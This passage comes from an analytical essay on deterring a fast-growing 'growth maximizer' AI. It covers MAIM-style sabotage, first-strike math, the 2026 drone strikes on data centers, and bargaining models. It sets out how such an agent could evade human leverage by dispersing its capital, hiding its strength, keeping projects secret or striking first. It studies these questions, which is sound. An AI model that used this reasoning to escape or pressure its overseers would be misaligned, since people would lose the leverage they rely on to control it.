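Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might go ahead anyway. They think the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods.

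### Does the threat survive a first strike?

In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other could retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes when a first strike pays. Let V be the prize for success, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I an upfront cost. Striking is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

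If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize has to exceed about 122 when the strike is 90% likely to work, but 9,100 when it is only 10% likely to. A state with well-protected missiles is therefore fairly safe. In the paper's model of an AI race, no state has such protection, because the first to build and control superintelligence would dominate its rivals before they could respond. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, also argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

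Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because rivals would sabotage a project before it could dominate them. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The reply meets the objection, but it also means the plan works only if states are ready to attack first.

A principal who relies on a counter-threat to protect her forest needs weapons that survive a first strike. If the maximizer can disable them before burning the forest, she hands over 47.5 units, as she would without a counter-threat, instead of 22.5.

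In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one country could gain a decisive lead when China and the United States were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Delaney later estimated the odds of each step in the argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. They are one person's guesses, but they show how a threat can probably fail even when each step is more likely than not to succeed.

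Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, because outsiders can see a chip factory more easily than a change in an algorithm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development but preserve access to safe applications.

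### Attacks on data centers in 2026

When most of these critics wrote, large data centers had not been tested in war. On March 1, 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the sites supported enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) describes disruption to banks, aviation and stock trading.

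Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data and computing resources held only at two of the sites. Mint's *Decoded* reports that most customers had nevertheless resumed business in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The attack did lasting damage to Amazon's property but much less to customers with copies elsewhere.

Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers in the autumn. The table draws mainly on Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) for the Russian strikes and ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) for the Ukrainian ones.

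| Date | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Services continued from backup sites |
| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | The center shut down and several television channels lost their broadcasts |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | The center shut down |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several sections stopped working |
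| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | The center shut down |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | The bank said its services continued |
| October 18 | Ukraine | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | The company disclosed little about the damage |

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, runs six data centers. It had practiced for losing one, but was unprepared when Ukraine hit three in four days. The Sasovo site reportedly housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). The Kaluga site, which opened only in 2023, had more than 3,800 server racks and a power capacity of 63 megawatts (Tom's Hardware, *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*).

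So a few drones reached half the company's sites and probably most of its capacity for training large AI models. ABC News calls data centers even softer targets than oil refineries, because a fairly small explosive charge can do lasting damage. Attackers can also disable a data center without destroying its servers, by cutting off its power or cooling.

Most experts cited by ABC News expect repairs to take months, if not years. If an owner doubles its capital every year, a two-year standstill would be as bad as losing three-quarters of that capital. But Yandex isn't growing at that rate, and much of its business continued.

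Replacing the machines may take longer than repairing the buildings. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* cites the researcher Oleg Shakirov, quoted in Politico, as saying that Russia has to import most of the equipment despite sanctions and high world demand. He adds that nobody really knows the extent of the damage. Mint also considers the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

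Russia is unusually short of chips, but every AI developer depends on a few suppliers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in leading AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. An opponent who did so would stop the maximizer from turning its income into more computing power, and would not destroy anything.

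Evidence that the attacks won concessions is harder to find. A senior official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians it could strike back in kind. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a count by Russian state media, lists six strikes on five Ukrainian centers in October. It doesn't give their dates, so some may have come before Ukraine's retaliation.

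Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy offered on November 1 to stop hitting Russian oil refineries if Washington supplied Patriot interceptor missiles, according to CNA's *Cyber attacks hit Russia, Ukraine after truce ends*. Donald Trump had blamed the refinery strikes for higher oil prices. Attacking one party's productive capital can thus give the attacker leverage over a third party that depends on what that capital produces.

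### Moving capital out of reach

Political thinkers have long argued that owners who can move their wealth have less to fear from rulers. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Albert Hirschman recalled Montesquieu's point that merchants with bills of exchange could send their fortunes anywhere without leaving a trace, so princes had to govern with more restraint. Carles Boix's *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) argues that voters can tax land and oil wells heavily because the owners cannot take them abroad. If capital can leave, voters have to keep taxes lower, and its owners have less reason to resist democracy.

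A growth maximizer owns both mobile and immobile capital. It can easily copy its software and designs to another continent, but its data centers and power stations are hard to move.

After the 2026 strikes on Yandex, Russian bots were easier to move than the company's supercomputers. The internet company Cloudflare found that the bots had moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, although one headline claimed that the strikes had "decimated" Russian bot traffic.

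Dispersal protects physical capital by making each strike less damaging. If Yandex had spread its capacity evenly over 60 sites instead of six, three successful strikes would have hit 5% of it rather than half. But each site needs power, cooling and fast connections, and computers that train a single model must exchange results constantly, which is harder over long distances. Small sites also lose the savings from building on a large scale.

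The owner also needs somewhere to move its data and services. Ukraine keeps important data in allied European countries and runs many services on Amazon's global network, while Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia. A maximizer that everyone regards as a permanent enemy would be more like Russia. Even if it found a host, the host could later seize its machines.

Keeping spare machines as insurance against attack slows growth much more than keeping spare copies of software. Suppose a maximizer would double its capital every year if all of it were working, but keeps 20% idle. If its growth rate falls in proportion, its capital doubles every 15 months instead. After ten years it has grown 256-fold rather than 1,024-fold, which leaves it with three-quarters less capital. If it had kept no reserve and a single early attack had destroyed half its capital, it would have ended up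 with only half less.

It could also make its data centers easier to move. *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026) mentions AI hardware in shipping containers for use in war zones. A container can be moved before an attack, but it still needs a lot of electricity wherever it goes.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect data centers with strong physical protection to take three to five times as long to build. Suppose a maximizer doubles its capital each year by building a copy of everything it owns. If protection makes each copy take three years, 100 units will grow to 400 in six years. Without protection, the maximizer could lose 60 of those 100 units in an attack on the first day and still have 2,560 after six years. Protection on this scale makes sense only if the maximizer expects repeated attacks or a single attack that would leave it with almost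 nothing.

Secrecy might cost less, but large data centers are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. A maximizer that hid its projects would also have trouble attracting customers and lenders, and might frighten its rivals into attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state that protected its AI program and refused inspections would confirm its rivals' fears. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

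### Leverage that fades

A maximizer that grows fast enough may not need to hide or protect anything. Suppose its capital starts at 100 units and doubles every year, while its opponent can always destroy 60 units. The share of its capital that the opponent could destroy (the share at risk) then halves every year.

| Years from now | Maximizer's capital | Share at risk | Setback from one attack | What a logarithmic maximizer can extract |
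| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 16 months | 2 |
| 1 | 200 | 30% | 6 months | 13 |
| 2 | 400 | 15% | 12 weeks | 18 |
| 3 | 800 | 7.5% | 6 weeks | 20 |

The last column applies the Nash solution to the earlier example of a forest worth 100 units to its owner. A maximizer with logarithmic utility demands very little at first because it could lose most of its capital. As it grows, losing the same 60 units reduces its utility less, and its demand approaches the 22.5 units that a maximizer with linear utility would extract from the start.

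The linear maximizer's demand stays at 22.5 units because losing 60 units is as bad for it when it owns 800 as when it owns 100. Threats against such an owner therefore don't weaken just because a smaller share of its holdings is at risk.

But 60 units may become a small sum to everyone. Suppose the forest's owner also doubles her capital every year and would always give up everything she owns to save the forest. If the costs of attack stay the same, the linear maximizer extracts 22.5% of her capital now, 36% after one year, 43% after two and 47% after three. By then, her weapon hardly helps her, because the forest is worth 800 units to her and she can still destroy only 60.

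She could try to improve her weapons as fast as the maximizer grows. If the amount she can destroy doubled every two years, the share at risk would be 30% after two years instead of 15%, but only 2% after ten.

Control over a necessary input may give a human-centered principal longer-lasting leverage. If every new data center needs memory chips from a supplier she controls, she can stall a maximizer with 800 units as thoroughly as one with 100, until it finds another supplier or learns to make the chips itself. If she has to choose between a larger arsenal and control over a hard-to-replace input, she may therefore do better with the input.

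### The temptation to act early

The weakening side may prefer to fight while it can still win. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when they could agree on a similar outcome and avoid the losses of war. One answer is that each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so they misjudge each other. Another is that they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. A declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

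Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause fighting in this way even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose two sides are disputing resources that yield 10 units this year and are worth another 90 after that. A war would destroy a fifth of the total, and the winner would take the rest. The weakening side has a 60% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance next year.

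If the weakening side fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units. If it waits, its rival can give it at most this year's 10 units. Next year, the rival only has to offer what the weakening side could then expect from a war, which is 0.3 × 72 = 21.6 units. Waiting is therefore worth at most 31.6 units, so the weakening side attacks.

Both sides would be better off with a lasting even split, since the rising side expects only 32 units from a war this year. But nothing would stop it from demanding a better deal next year. If the weakening side's chance of winning fell only from 60% to 55%, waiting could be worth up to 49.6 units to that side, and the two sides could avoid a war. Fast growth is dangerous because it leaves so little time to compensate the weakening side for waiting.

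The forest's owner would have the same reason to doubt a growth maximizer's promise of restraint.

Her position is more urgent if she can attack every year. Starting at 100 units, the maximizer falls to 40 after the first attack and grows back to 80. The second attack leaves it with 20, which doubles to 40, and the third destroys it. But if she waits until it has 200 units, it falls to 140, grows to 280, falls to 220 and then grows to 440. The tipping point is 120 units, where the maximizer loses 60 units in an attack and regains 60 over the following year. It reaches that point in about three months, and if she starts any later, yearly attacks can't contain it.

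The maximizer can work this out too, so it has a reason to hide its strength or strike first. Both sides may hesitate if bystanders would gain from the fight. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it no longer hoped to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models.

A maximizer could make a promise of restraint believable by leaving something important within its opponent's reach. It might let her inspect its data centers, or keep buying an input that she could withhold. As the maximizer grew, such arrangements would have to cover its new capital. Buying the input would also slow its growth if the input was worse or more expensive than what it could make itself.

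### Would defense dominate in space?

If growth continues beyond Earth, the share at risk depends on whether an owner can defend one star system against attackers from another. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave a figure of "perhaps like 80%" for defense dominance, and inferred that leaving locusts unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter agreed with Carlsmith that people would need strong safeguards wherever defense does not win, and while they are unsure whether it will.

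Distance helps a defender against invasion, because the invading fleet has to carry its weapons across light-years while the defender can use the output of a whole star. An attacker who wants only to destroy has an easier task. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT. Launched from ten light-years away, it would arrive only about five weeks after the first light from its launch. An owner couldn't move a planet out of the way, but could spread its machines over many small objects that can dodge. That might again favor the growth maximizer, since nobody can disperse a forest this way.

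If defense does win, threats between star systems lose most of their force. The human-centered principal can no longer endanger the maximizer's distant factories, and the maximizer can't endanger a forest that she has managed to protect. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could free people from competitive pressure, alongside world government and strong cooperation between many parties. Communities that can defend themselves with few resources don't have to copy the practices of their most aggressive neighbors.

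Defense would then preserve whatever division of resources the two sides had reached when it became effective. A maximizer that had already gained half the reachable galaxies by threatening people on Earth could keep them.

The commenter also mentioned vacuum decay as a possible exception. In this hypothetical process, a bubble of space in a more stable state would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could start it, ordinary defenses would be useless, and people would need to police every place where it could begin. A small owner could then make the same demand as the 1% in Christiano's example, and a growth maximizer that already owned most of the galaxies would have the most to lose.
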